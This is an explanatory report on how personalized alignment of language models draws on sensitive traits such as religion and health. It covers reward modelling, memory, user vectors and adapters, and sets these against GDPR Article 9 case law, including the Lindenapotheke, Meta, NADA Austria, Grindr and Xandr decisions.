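# Special-category data rules and the legal limits of personalized alignment

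## How models learn preferences and where sensitive traits come in

Personalized alignment means training or steering an AI model so that its answers fit the values and preferences of a particular person or group. It grew out of ordinary alignment, in which developers adjust a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to one common standard of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep that standard as a limit and fit personal preferences within it. Two of their imaginary users ask what happens after death. One wants a biological answer, while the other wants biblical teaching and the comfort of faith. To serve the second user well, a system has to act on information about that person's religion.

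Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, forbids organisations to process special-category data unless a listed exception applies. These are data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetics, health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with biometric data that identify a person. Many other countries have comparable rules. Yet the preferences that make personalization worth having are often linked to these characteristics. How far a developer may go in serving a religious or political minority according to its own values depends a good deal on how information about those beliefs enters the system, which is partly a technical matter.

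### From choices to a score

Developers teach chat models what people like mainly through comparisons. They show a person a prompt and two candidate answers and ask which is better. After collecting many thousands of these choices, they train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard recipe. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that ties the gap between two scores to the probability of a choice:

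P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

Training uses the formula in reverse, estimating scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the current scores imply a probability that a person would choose that way. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is larger for choices the scores made less likely. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the scoring model's weights to reduce the total penalty, until the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as a single set of scores can. Finally, the developer trains the chat model to write answers that score well, while a second term in the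 objective keeps it close to its starting behaviour. Researchers call the whole sequence reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### What pooling does to a minority

The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer. It has no input for the person who chose. Suppose that 80% of users prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 0.9, and that the other 20% prefer answer 1 with probability only 0.2. Pooling everybody's choices gives

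0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76

and the score gap that reproduces 0.76 is about 1.15 in favour of answer 1. Had the developer fitted the two groups separately, the larger would have produced a gap of 2.20 in favour of answer 1 and the smaller a gap of 1.39 in favour of answer 2. For one user in five, then, the shared reward points the wrong way. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that pooled training settles on exactly this weighted average. They also prove a minimum error for each group, which rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences move away from everyone else's.

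The last stage of training greatly increases the tilt. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the best policy under the usual objective raises each answer's share of support to the power 1/β, where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, a split of 0.76 to 0.24 becomes odds of roughly 100,000 to 1. An answer that the smaller group would pick four times in five almost disappears. Real training runs only approach this optimum, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figure. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training the reward model, which discards the 24%.

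Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect, using annotators simulated by GPT-4 rather than people. They built two groups with opposed preferences and trained one reward model on mixtures of the two. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted one group's choices 66.8% of the time and the other's 70.4%. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

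Pooling favours the majority view, which helps remove random error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to such error. But pooling does not distinguish careless choices from settled convictions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a college-application assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most feedback ranks other content above information on the Pell Grant, a US award for students from low-income families, so training removes that information. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of advice they depend on.

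Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the learned scores rank each answer by how often it wins on average against the others. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. Under it, answers that most people find acceptable tend to rank above those that a few people want badly and the rest do not want.

### A case: 4,000 users who fast

Suppose a general assistant has 100,000 users, and 4,000 of them observe a religious fast, with no food or drink from dawn to sunset for several weeks. They want answers about health and diet that respect the fast. One of them asks when to take a tablet that must be taken with food twice a day. The usual answer is breakfast and dinner, but a more useful answer for this person is the meals before dawn and after sunset, with advice to check the spacing with a pharmacist.

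If the two groups chose between those answers at the rates in the example above, the pooled preference for the ordinary answer would be 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.2, or 87.2%. At a β of 0.1, the trained model would favour it by more than 200 million to 1. Slocum and colleagues propose a training objective that can reproduce the population's split, but this would not help much here, because the assistant would give everybody the fasting answer about one time in eight, and most of them have no use for it. The 4,000 need an assistant that answers them differently from the other 96,000.

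A user can give a model context by typing "I am fasting" into every question. Personalization spares users that repetition and supplies the context when they do not think to mention the fast.

### Four ways to answer different people differently

The simplest method is to put a profile or memory in the prompt. The system stores text about the user and adds the relevant part to each new question, so the model receives "observes a daytime fast this month" along with the question about tablets. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have persistent memory. ChatGPT's began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, most of them prompted by strong cues such as a request to remember something. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a replacement that works through past chats in the background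 and builds a picture of the user without being asked. In one of its examples, a user mentions being vegetarian once and afterwards gets vegetarian meal plans; a mention of fasting could be used in the same way.

A second method represents each person by a learned user vector, a list of numbers that the system computes from past choices or messages and gives to the model along with the prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions that encode user information in the same numerical form in which a model takes in words, which avoids long and lossy text profiles. Some vectors have readable entries. Guan and colleagues describe one in which each entry records a stance between −1 and 1 on a named dimension. Multiplying each stance by an answer's rating on that dimension and adding the results gives the user's verdict on the answer.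 Other vectors come directly from training, and their entries have no names. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that people with similar preferences then have vectors that are close together. The fasting users could therefore end up with similar vectors even though nobody had asked them about religion.

The third method gives each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the large model's behaviour without changing the model's own weights. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Guan and colleagues report that such modules are under 1% of the size of the model, measured in parameters, and Gârbacea points to a system that serves thousands of them from a single graphics processor. A developer can train an adapter on a server or, in some designs, on the user's own phone. The developer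 may not need a separate training run for each person. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes a method that converts a user's profile and history directly into a full set of adapter weights.

The fourth is a group-conditioned model, which takes a group label or a sample of a group's choices as an input. The 4,000 fasting users would share one variant. *PAFO* (2026), for instance, first trains a reward model on everyone's data, which yields a model of the majority's taste, and then continues training it on the minority's data to obtain a specialised one. This requires knowing during training who belongs to which group. Some designs also combine methods, for example by stacking a personal adapter on a group adapter.

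The same fact about a person can reach a model in several of these ways. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, gave each of 152 users a profile on the Schwartz scale, a psychologist's inventory of basic values that includes attachment to tradition. They then applied the profiles as text in the prompt, as a numerical adjustment to the model's internal activity, and through LoRA training. Every version used only the values relevant to the question, which worked better than putting the whole profile in the prompt. A law that covered only readable profiles would apply to the first version but not to the other two.

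### Stated, inferred and implicit traits

A sensitive trait is a personal characteristic that falls in one of the GDPR's special categories. It can enter a personalized system when the user states it, as when the fasting user writes it in a chat or enters it in the settings. This leaves an explicit record of the trait.

A system can also infer a sensitive trait and record it. If a user asks several questions about meals before dawn, the system might save the memory entry "User is Muslim". That guess would be reasonable but sometimes wrong, since Bahá'ís also fast during daylight.

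Two audits of ChatGPT's memory indicate how much sensitive material accumulates. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 entries donated by users, mostly in Europe and the United States, and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a request from the user. About 7% of entries held special-category data, most often on health, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 7,051 entries from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found that ChatGPT had created about 95% without a request and that 41% contained what they class as health disclosures.

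Dash and colleagues judged 84% of entries to be directly grounded in what the user had written, so most of the entries the system saves unasked record stated facts rather than inferences. The 41% figure is also a high estimate, because well over half of those entries record an age, gender or occupation that someone gave as background to a health question. Entries on symptoms, stigmatized conditions, clinical identifiers and places of care number 515, or about 7% of the total. Both studies used a language model to classify the data, and in the first it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Zaman and Hoque describe a subtler form of inference, in which the memory system recorded passing complaints as lasting conditions, such as a cough that became "persistent" in the user's profile.

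Both audits cover the older saved notes, not the background system that OpenAI has since introduced. OpenAI says on one help page that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health, unless the user asks. Another page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and that the summary users can inspect may leave things out.

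Finally, the trait may stay implicit, in a vector or in weights that nobody labels. Gârbacea argues in a position paper that political views, health and sexual orientation can be predicted from innocuous-looking preferences, but the paper includes no measurements on user vectors or adapters. The fasting case shows why the worry is plausible. The odds that a random user fasts are 1 to 24. If fasting users pick the fast-respecting answer 80% of the time and others pick it 10% of the time, each such pick multiplies the odds by eight, provided the choices are independent. One pick raises the probability that the user fasts to 25%, a second to 73% and a third to more than 95%.

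That calculation assumes someone already knows how fasting people choose. Without that knowledge, an algorithm may or may not find the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues ran one that alternates between guessing each user's group and refitting a reward model for each group, and after four rounds it had placed every simulated user correctly. The test was easy because the two groups had sharply opposed preferences and the data showed which choices came from the same user. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices from people with differing preferences cannot, in general, reveal the hidden distribution of those preferences, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers to recover it.

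### The basic terms of data protection

Under the GDPR, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. An account number that can be traced to one user qualifies, even without a name. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and is legally responsible for the processing. In the fasting case, that is the company that runs the assistant, even if it rents its computers from someone else. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person or predict something about them, such as their health, interests or behaviour.

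A memory entry that records a user's religious fast is plainly personal data, and a company that infers from her questions that she probably fasts is profiling her. The vector that represents her preferences is also personal data because it relates to one account holder, whatever its entries mean. Whether its unlabelled numbers also count as data about her religion is harder to settle and depends on the wording of Article 9.

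## What Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits and permits

Article 9(1) words its ban differently for different special categories. It forbids processing data "revealing" race or ethnicity, politics, belief or union membership, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing means nearly anything a company can do with data, including collecting, storing, combining and erasing it. Training a reward model on a user's choices therefore counts as processing, as does copying a memory entry into a prompt.

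The word "revealing" in Article 9 is difficult to interpret. A user who writes "I am a Muslim" reveals a religious belief on any reading. A record of the answers she preferred reveals one only by inference, and until 2022 lawyers could argue that this was not enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts across the EU, has since ruled that an inference can be enough.

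### Two tests for the same data

A controller needs a legal ground to process any personal data. Article 6(1) lists the only six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. The controller must also follow the general principles in Article 5, including data minimisation, which limits the data to what the purpose of the processing requires.

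A controller processing special-category data must also come within one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2). In *Case C-474/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union advised an Austrian court on the online publication of doping bans. If the published details were health data, the Austrian court would have to assess proportionality under Articles 5 and 6 and then check whether an Article 9 exception applied (paragraph 95).

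Two of the six grounds in Article 6 look well suited to a personalized assistant. A developer could argue that remembering the user is part of the service she signed up for, or that improving the product is a legitimate interest. The Court of Justice of the European Union examined both arguments in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023. Germany's competition authority had objected to how Facebook collected data about its users from other websites and apps and linked that data to their accounts.

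The Court held that processing based on contract must be objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose, not merely useful (paragraphs 98 and 99). Personalized content did not appear to meet that standard, because Facebook could offer an equivalent network without it (paragraph 102). The Court accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest (paragraph 122), but doubted that this interest could outweigh the rights of Facebook's users, given the scale of the tracking and that users could not reasonably expect it. An assistant whose users knowingly switch on a memory feature has a better case than Facebook had. An assistant sold specifically as a companion to religious observance would have a better case still, since an equivalent product without personalization is hard to imagine.

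Contract or legitimate interests alone cannot justify processing special-category data, because Article 9(2) contains no general exception for contract and none for legitimate interests. The closest is point (h), which covers health care under a contract with a health professional. Under Recital 51, in the GDPR's preamble, the law should provide for each exception expressly because the use of these data can create significant risks to people's fundamental rights. Most of the exceptions depend on a choice by the person concerned or on legislation, whereas contract and legitimate interests both begin with the company's own account of what its service needs or how its interests compare with the user's.

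### The exceptions a developer might use

Several of the ten exceptions are of little use to the developer of a general assistant because they cover matters such as employment law, medical emergencies, legal claims, public health, and the records that religious, political and trade union bodies keep on their own members. Four others are more likely to be useful.

The first exception, in Article 9(2)(a), is explicit consent. Ordinary consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and Article 9 requires that it also be explicit and tied to one or more specified purposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union added in *Lindenapotheke* (2024, paragraph 93) that the company must have presented the processing and its purposes accurately, comprehensively and in a form that people can easily understand. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing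 must be as easy as agreeing. A dominant company may rely on consent, but its market position is an important factor in deciding whether users agreed freely, and the company must prove that they did. National law can rule out consent for some uses.

Point (e) covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice read this narrowly in the Meta case, asking whether the person had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public (paragraph 77). Visiting a website never meets that standard. Clicking a "Like" button or filling in a form meets it only if the person has knowingly chosen beforehand to let an unlimited number of people see the data. The exception covers only data about the person who published them, so if someone writes openly about a brother's illness, it does not apply to the brother's data.

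Private conversations with an assistant plainly fall outside this exception. A harder question, which the privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems brought to the Court in a case against Meta, is what a company may do with a trait that someone has disclosed in public. *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (Rantos, 2024), an Advocate General's opinion advising the judges, sets out the facts. Schrems had never put his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, yet he regularly received advertisements aimed at gay men, which Facebook had based on an analysis of his interests. He also said he had received an advertisement for a politician because he resembled other people who liked her. In February 2019 he mentioned his orientation at a public panel discussion in Vienna, while criticising this practice.

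SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* reports that the judges thought Schrems might have made his orientation manifestly public by this remark, but left the Austrian Supreme Court to decide. Even if he had, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) that the remark did not authorise Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered from outside websites and apps, to personalise advertising. The court also held that data minimisation forbids a platform to combine all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. The ruling concerned advertising, but a developer whose assistant builds a permanent profile from every past chat would have to explain why the principle should apply differently there.

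Point (j) covers research, archiving and statistics. The GDPR's preamble gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company can in principle qualify. The company still needs to rely on an EU or national law that is proportionate and includes safeguards. A study that measures how badly a pooled reward model serves a religious minority fits the exception fairly well, but the routine operation of a commercial assistant does not, even if the company describes each release as an experiment.

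Point (g), substantial public interest, also requires a law, so the company cannot rely on its own judgment that its product is good for society. In the doping case, the Court of Justice accepted at paragraph 72 that this exception might cover the publication of athletes' health data, because Austrian anti-doping law required bans to appear online, but it left the national court to verify that the law was proportionate. A similar argument came up for Meta under Article 6. Research "for social good" could in theory be a public task, but at paragraph 133 of the Meta judgment the Court thought it unlikely that anyone had entrusted such a task to an essentially commercial business.

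### How inferences came within the rule

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to file declarations of interests, and its ethics commission published much of their content online. The declarations named the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. The head of one such body, called OT in the judgment, failed to file a declaration and challenged the sanction that followed. Anyone who reads a spouse's name next to the declarant's can usually work out whether the couple are of the same sex, even though the spouse's name is not sensitive in itself.

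In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) (C-184/20), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the verb "reveal" fits data that disclose something indirectly, through deduction or cross-referencing, whereas "concerning" seems to require a more direct link (paragraph 123). On that reading, religion and politics would have had broader protection than health and sexual orientation. The Court rejected the distinction because the GDPR itself defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" information about a person's health (paragraph 124). The Court also considered the rule's purpose, which is to give people a high level of protection where misuse could do particular harm. Excluding data that disclose a trait indirectly would make that protection less effective (paragraph 127). Publishing the spouse's name therefore counted as processing special-category data.

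For personalized alignment, Article 9's wording matters as much as the Court's result. The Court had to read "concerning" broadly to cover data from which sexual orientation can be deduced. Religious belief falls under "revealing", which the Court read as already covering deduction.

OT concerned information the state had published online, so a company could still argue that its private analysis was different. A year later, the Court of Justice ruled out most of that argument in the Meta case. Facebook collected records of visits to other sites and apps, including some that related to special categories, and linked them to user accounts. At paragraph 73 the Court held that this is special-category processing whenever it allows a protected trait to be revealed, whether the user's or somebody else's. A visit could be enough even if the person entered nothing on the site. At paragraph 72 the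 Court left the German court to determine whether the data "actually" allowed this, alone or in combination with the account, so it did not rule that every such visit reveals a trait.

The Meta judgment also holds that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the controller is trying to obtain information of that kind (paragraph 69). Because the risks to people are significant, Article 9 aims to prohibit the processing irrespective of its stated purpose (paragraph 70). The rule on accuracy makes sense because an employer or a relative who finds the entry "User is gay" can act on it whether or not it is true. The rule on intent is harder on developers with good motives, since a company that profiles religious users to serve them better is in the same position under Article 9(1) as one that profiles them to sell advertising. The European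 Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025 and still under negotiation, would change parts of Article 9.

Under paragraph 89, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set within the prohibition unless an exception applies. Chat histories are mixed datasets, since a user may ask about a spreadsheet in one message and chemotherapy in the next. A developer could try to separate the two by running a classifier over each message as it arrives, but this would help only as far as the classifier is accurate, and the classifier has to process the sensitive messages to find them.

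In the third case, a German pharmacist used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist was processing customers' health data without their explicit consent. The Court of Justice held that the orders were health data, contrary to the Advocate General's advice. It reasoned at paragraph 84 that an order links a medicine and its therapeutic uses to a person identifiable by name or address, and so allows a conclusion about that person's health.

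The Court held at paragraph 90 that the orders are health data even though customers may be buying for someone else. It is enough that the medicine is intended for the customer "with a certain degree of probability". The Court added at paragraph 91 that the data may also reveal the health of another identifiable person, such as a relative who receives the parcel. It also refused to distinguish between more and less serious medicines, so a record of buying a mild painkiller has the same protection as a record of buying a cancer drug.

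The law firm Baker McKenzie, summarising the three judgments, concludes that the probability of a deduction is irrelevant. That goes somewhat further than paragraph 90, where the Court required a certain degree of probability without saying how much. The firm's practical examples are still useful, such as its warning to traders that selling halal or kosher products online may involve processing data about religion. An assistant that helps people plan meals around a fast is in a similar situation.

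### The limit drawn in the doping case

If any data from which someone might guess a trait counted as special-category data, Article 9 would cover almost all personal data, since a surname can suggest ethnic origin and a postcode may suggest religion. The three judgments gave companies little help in working out which data fall outside the category. On 14 July 2026 the Court of Justice, sitting as a Grand Chamber, settled part of that question in the NADA Austria case.

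Four athletes had received bans for breaking anti-doping rules. Austria's anti-doping agency, NADA, kept an online list of each athlete's name, sport, violation and sanction. A separate legal committee issued press releases that also named the prohibited substance. The athletes wanted both bodies to remove their details, arguing in part that these were health data. The Court repeated the Lindenapotheke test, under which data count as health data if someone can deduce information about a person's health from them, but applied it more cautiously than before.

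A ban alone is not in principle health data, because without the name or category of the substance or method, nothing in the publication connects the rule violation to the athlete's health (paragraph 65). Even the name of a substance in an athlete's body is generally insufficient (paragraph 66), but it can become health data when combined with other information about the athlete. The Court gave the example of someone who takes a prohibited substance because of a specific medical condition but has not applied for the exemption available to patients (paragraph 68). It left the Austrian court to examine the actual press releases.

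This is a little hard to reconcile with the pharmacy case, where the name of a product and the name of a customer were enough. The difference may lie in why people usually have the substance. Most customers buy medicine because they or someone close to them is unwell, whereas an athlete who takes a banned drug is usually trying to win, so linking a person to a substance suggests illness for the customer but hardly does for the athlete. The Court did not give this explanation, but it fits the Court's insistence on context, and it would mean that a merely possible inference is not enough.

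The judgments also do not settle who must be able to make the deduction. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) advises organisations to ask whether an average reader could make the connection. That test is sensible for a public web page but much less suitable for data that only the company sees, because a company that can compare one user's records with those of millions of others can deduce things that no ordinary reader could. Recital 51 stresses the risks that arise from the context of processing, which is a reason to judge private profiling by what the company itself could deduce.

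### Sensitive data that users supply about others

In August 2018, an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace falsely claimed that a woman offered sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number without her permission, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025). Russmedia, the company that ran the site, had not written the advertisement, but in December 2025 the European Court of Justice held the company responsible for processing her personal data (C-492/23).

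According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the judgment, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publication and verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. Otherwise, it must refuse the advertisement unless another exception applies. PwC's *ECJ* adds that the operator cannot avoid these duties by relying on the EU's liability exemption for companies that host other people's content.

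Commentators doubt that the ruling requires every service that accepts text from users to screen it for special-category data about third parties, although a broad reading would. *Image rights and false claims* (Woods, 2025) records disagreement over whether the judgment applies beyond its own setting, and a commentary on LexBlog notes that the Court stressed the severity of the harm and the particular way Russmedia ran its marketplace. A private assistant does not publish what users tell it to the whole internet, so the case is more relevant to a developer whose product lets users share chats or publish custom assistants built from other people's messages.

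### Three related bans

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. Where the GDPR allows such a decision, Article 22(4) forbids the company to base it on special-category data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the company must have suitable safeguards. Advice on when to take a tablet will rarely count as such a decision, but an insurer that used the same user profile to screen claims could be making one.

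Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data. Baker McKenzie notes that the ban has no exemptions, so even explicit consent does not lift it. It covers advertisements, not an assistant's answers, and applies only to platforms that spread users' content to the public. A company that runs both a social network and an assistant could use a consenting user's religion to adapt the assistant's answers, but not to choose the advertisements in her social network feed.

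Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has also prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to sort individual people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include health. The ban applies even if the person consents. It does not cover an assistant that works only from the content of typed messages, but it could well cover a voice assistant that guesses users' religion from the way they speak.

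### The test applied to the 4,000 users who fast

Suppose one of the fasting users says she is observing Ramadan and asks when to take a named medicine. Her message contains two kinds of special-category data. The fast reveals her religion and, by the reasoning in *Lindenapotheke*, the medicine reveals something about her health when linked to her account. On a strict reading of Article 9, the company needs an exception even to answer her. It has a good argument that its contract with her provides a legal basis under Article 6, because no assistant can answer a question without processing it, but that does not satisfy Article 9.

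Of the four exceptions, explicit consent is the only realistic one for the everyday service. The exception for data a person has made public doesn't apply, because she wrote in a private chat. The research exception could cover a study of how well the assistant serves people who fast, but only if a law supports it. The substantial public interest exception would also require a law that covers the company's service. The company can't safely treat her message itself as explicit consent, because she volunteered the information to get an answer and may not have known that the company would store it or train a model on it. Her consent would also cover only her own data. If she asks the same question for her father, the company is processing information about his religion and health without his consent.

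Suppose a user never mentions religion, but the system saves "User is Muslim" after she asks several questions about meals before dawn. Article 9 applies to that entry even if she is in fact Bahá'í and nobody at the company wanted to know her religion. Storing "observes a daytime fast this month" would be better data minimisation and avoid the false label, but someone could still deduce a religious belief from it, particularly if the month is Ramadan. A group label shared by all 4,000 users could also reveal a religious belief for each account that carries it.

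It is less clear when her choices alone begin to reveal the fast, and the Court has given no threshold. In the earlier calculation, one choice of a fast-respecting answer put the probability that a user fasts at 25%, and three put it above 95%. A single choice looks closer to the bare doping ban, since three out of four people who make it do not fast. After three choices, the inference is stronger than many that a pharmacist could draw from an order for cold medicine, which might be for anyone in the household.

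Finally, the company might store only a learned vector or an adapter, with no readable statement about the fast. None of these judgments concerned numbers that a person cannot interpret. The company could argue from NADA Austria that there must be some real connection between the data and the trait, and that unlabelled decimals have none. But someone with access to the system can test for a connection by loading her vector, asking when to take a tablet with food, and seeing whether the answer is breakfast and dinner or the meals before dawn and after sunset. If the vector reliably produces the second answer for her and the first for most other people, that person can deduce that she fasts, so the company's argument gets weaker as the personalization gets better at learning what she needs.

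## What European regulators and courts have decided about inferred traits

Like a learned vector, much of the data that advertising companies trade has no readable label. Several European authorities have already decided what an identifier alone or a statistical guess reveals about a person. The most instructive cases concern a dating app and a postal company, so developers of personalized models have to apply them by analogy.

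### Using an app as evidence of sexual orientation

Grindr is a dating app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people. From July 2018 to April 2020, it gave advertising companies data about its users in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. Grindr sent each user's location, IP address, age, gender and advertising ID (a number advertisers use to recognise a phone), and the fact that they were on Grindr, according to *Norwegian DPA imposes fine against Grindr LLC* (2021), a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in January 2020, and Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined Grindr NOK 65 million (about €6 million) in December 2021.

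In *Administrative Fine Against Grindr LLC* (2021), Datatilsynet concluded that the app's name alongside a user's identifier was enough for Article 9 to cover the data. Being a Grindr user strongly indicates that someone belongs to a sexual minority, and this appears to be correct in most cases. The authority did not need to know whether a particular user was gay or bisexual, because belonging to any sexual minority can expose a person to prejudice. How the advertising companies later used the data also made no difference.

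Grindr relied on European guidance about security cameras, under which footage of a person in a wheelchair is not always special-category data if nobody is trying to deduce anything from it. Datatilsynet replied that the guidance concerns indiscriminate filming, which captures sensitive details by chance. A camera inside a mosque or a cancer ward is different, even if it is there only for security, because its operator can foresee that it will record sensitive facts about the people it films. The authority considered Grindr's data-sharing comparable to the camera in the mosque or cancer ward.

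A general assistant is more like the camera in the street, since only 4,000 of its 100,000 users happen to fast. An assistant marketed to observant Muslims is more like the camera in the mosque. Its list of account holders would probably be data about religion, so the company would need an Article 9 exception from the moment users sign up. A memory feature on a general assistant falls in between, because its designers can foresee that a system built to save lasting facts will save some about health and belief. The Court of Justice's later ruling against Meta also weakens the street-camera defence, since it made the controller's intentions irrelevant.

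Grindr warned that this reasoning would also apply to travel agencies and hotels that welcome gay customers. Datatilsynet answered that most of Grindr's examples gave weaker indications of a sensitive trait. It evidently thought the strength of the link mattered, but it set no threshold. It also rejected the argument that users had made their orientation public by creating a profile, because sharing something with a community of peers is different from showing it to the general public. A user who mentions her fast in a workspace shared with other members of her mosque could make the same argument against a developer who called the information public.

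The case also depended on whether users had validly consented. New users saw the full privacy policy, then had to choose "Accept" or "Cancel", and anyone who cancelled could not register. Grindr pointed out that the paid version carried no third-party advertising, but users could reach that version only after accepting the policy, it cost about a dollar a day, and Grindr had not made clear that paying would stop the data-sharing. Grindr had also conceded that the app would work equally well without targeted advertising, which made it hard to justify refusing service to people who did not want the advertising. An assistant that uses one "I agree" button to cover answering questions, keeping a long-term memory and training future models would have a similar defect.

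Norway's Privacy Appeals Board upheld the fine in 2023, the Oslo District Court upheld it in 2024, and the Borgarting Court of Appeal dismissed Grindr's appeal in October 2025. PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5m Grindr fine for data sharing violations* reports that the appeal judges classed the app's identifier as information about both sexual orientation and sexual relations. They found that Grindr had acted intentionally because its staff knowingly chose to share the data, and they rejected common industry practice as an excuse. They also confirmed that each country in the European Economic Area can separately fine a company that, like Grindr, has no lead regulator in the area. According to the law firm CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Norway* (2026), Grindr did not appeal further, so the fine is final.

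### Xandr and borrowed consent

AppNexus, later renamed Xandr and now part of Microsoft, was one of the companies that received Grindr data. It worked in real-time bidding, the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a person sees as an app loads. Xandr ran one platform for apps selling advertising space and another for advertisers buying it.

Datatilsynet's decision against Xandr is dated 2 October 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000* (2026), Datatilsynet found that Xandr had processed at least the fact that individuals were using Grindr, along with their advertising IDs and IP addresses, and that these were data concerning sexual orientation. Xandr needed explicit consent but had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, which was invalid. Datatilsynet found Xandr at least negligent.

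Xandr argued that it only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent. The authority found that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them, so it was a joint controller in both of its roles (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). Each joint controller must check that consent is valid and covers its own processing, and a contract cannot transfer that duty. Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council pointed out that none of the users would even have known that Xandr existed (quoted in Kaldestad, 2026, *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros*).

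This matters to any developer that receives information about its users from other companies. Suppose a prayer-times app lets people link their accounts to a general assistant, so the assistant's developer learns which of its users have the app. If the developer uses that information for its own purposes, such as improving its predictions of what users prefer, it is probably a joint controller and would have to check what the app's users agreed to. A contractual promise that the app has obtained all necessary consents would not be enough. The same applies to purchased preference data with religious labels if the people in it are still identifiable.

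The fine is NOK 92 million, the largest that Datatilsynet has imposed. This is converted to about €8.5 million in the decision and by the Consumer Council and the privacy group noyb, and to €8.6 million in the authority's press release and by the European Data Protection Board. The legal maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Datatilsynet used Xandr's own turnover, which made the maximum €20 million, whereas 4% of Microsoft's turnover would have been more than $10 billion. A large AI company's fine could therefore depend far more on which company's turnover counts than on how serious the breach was.

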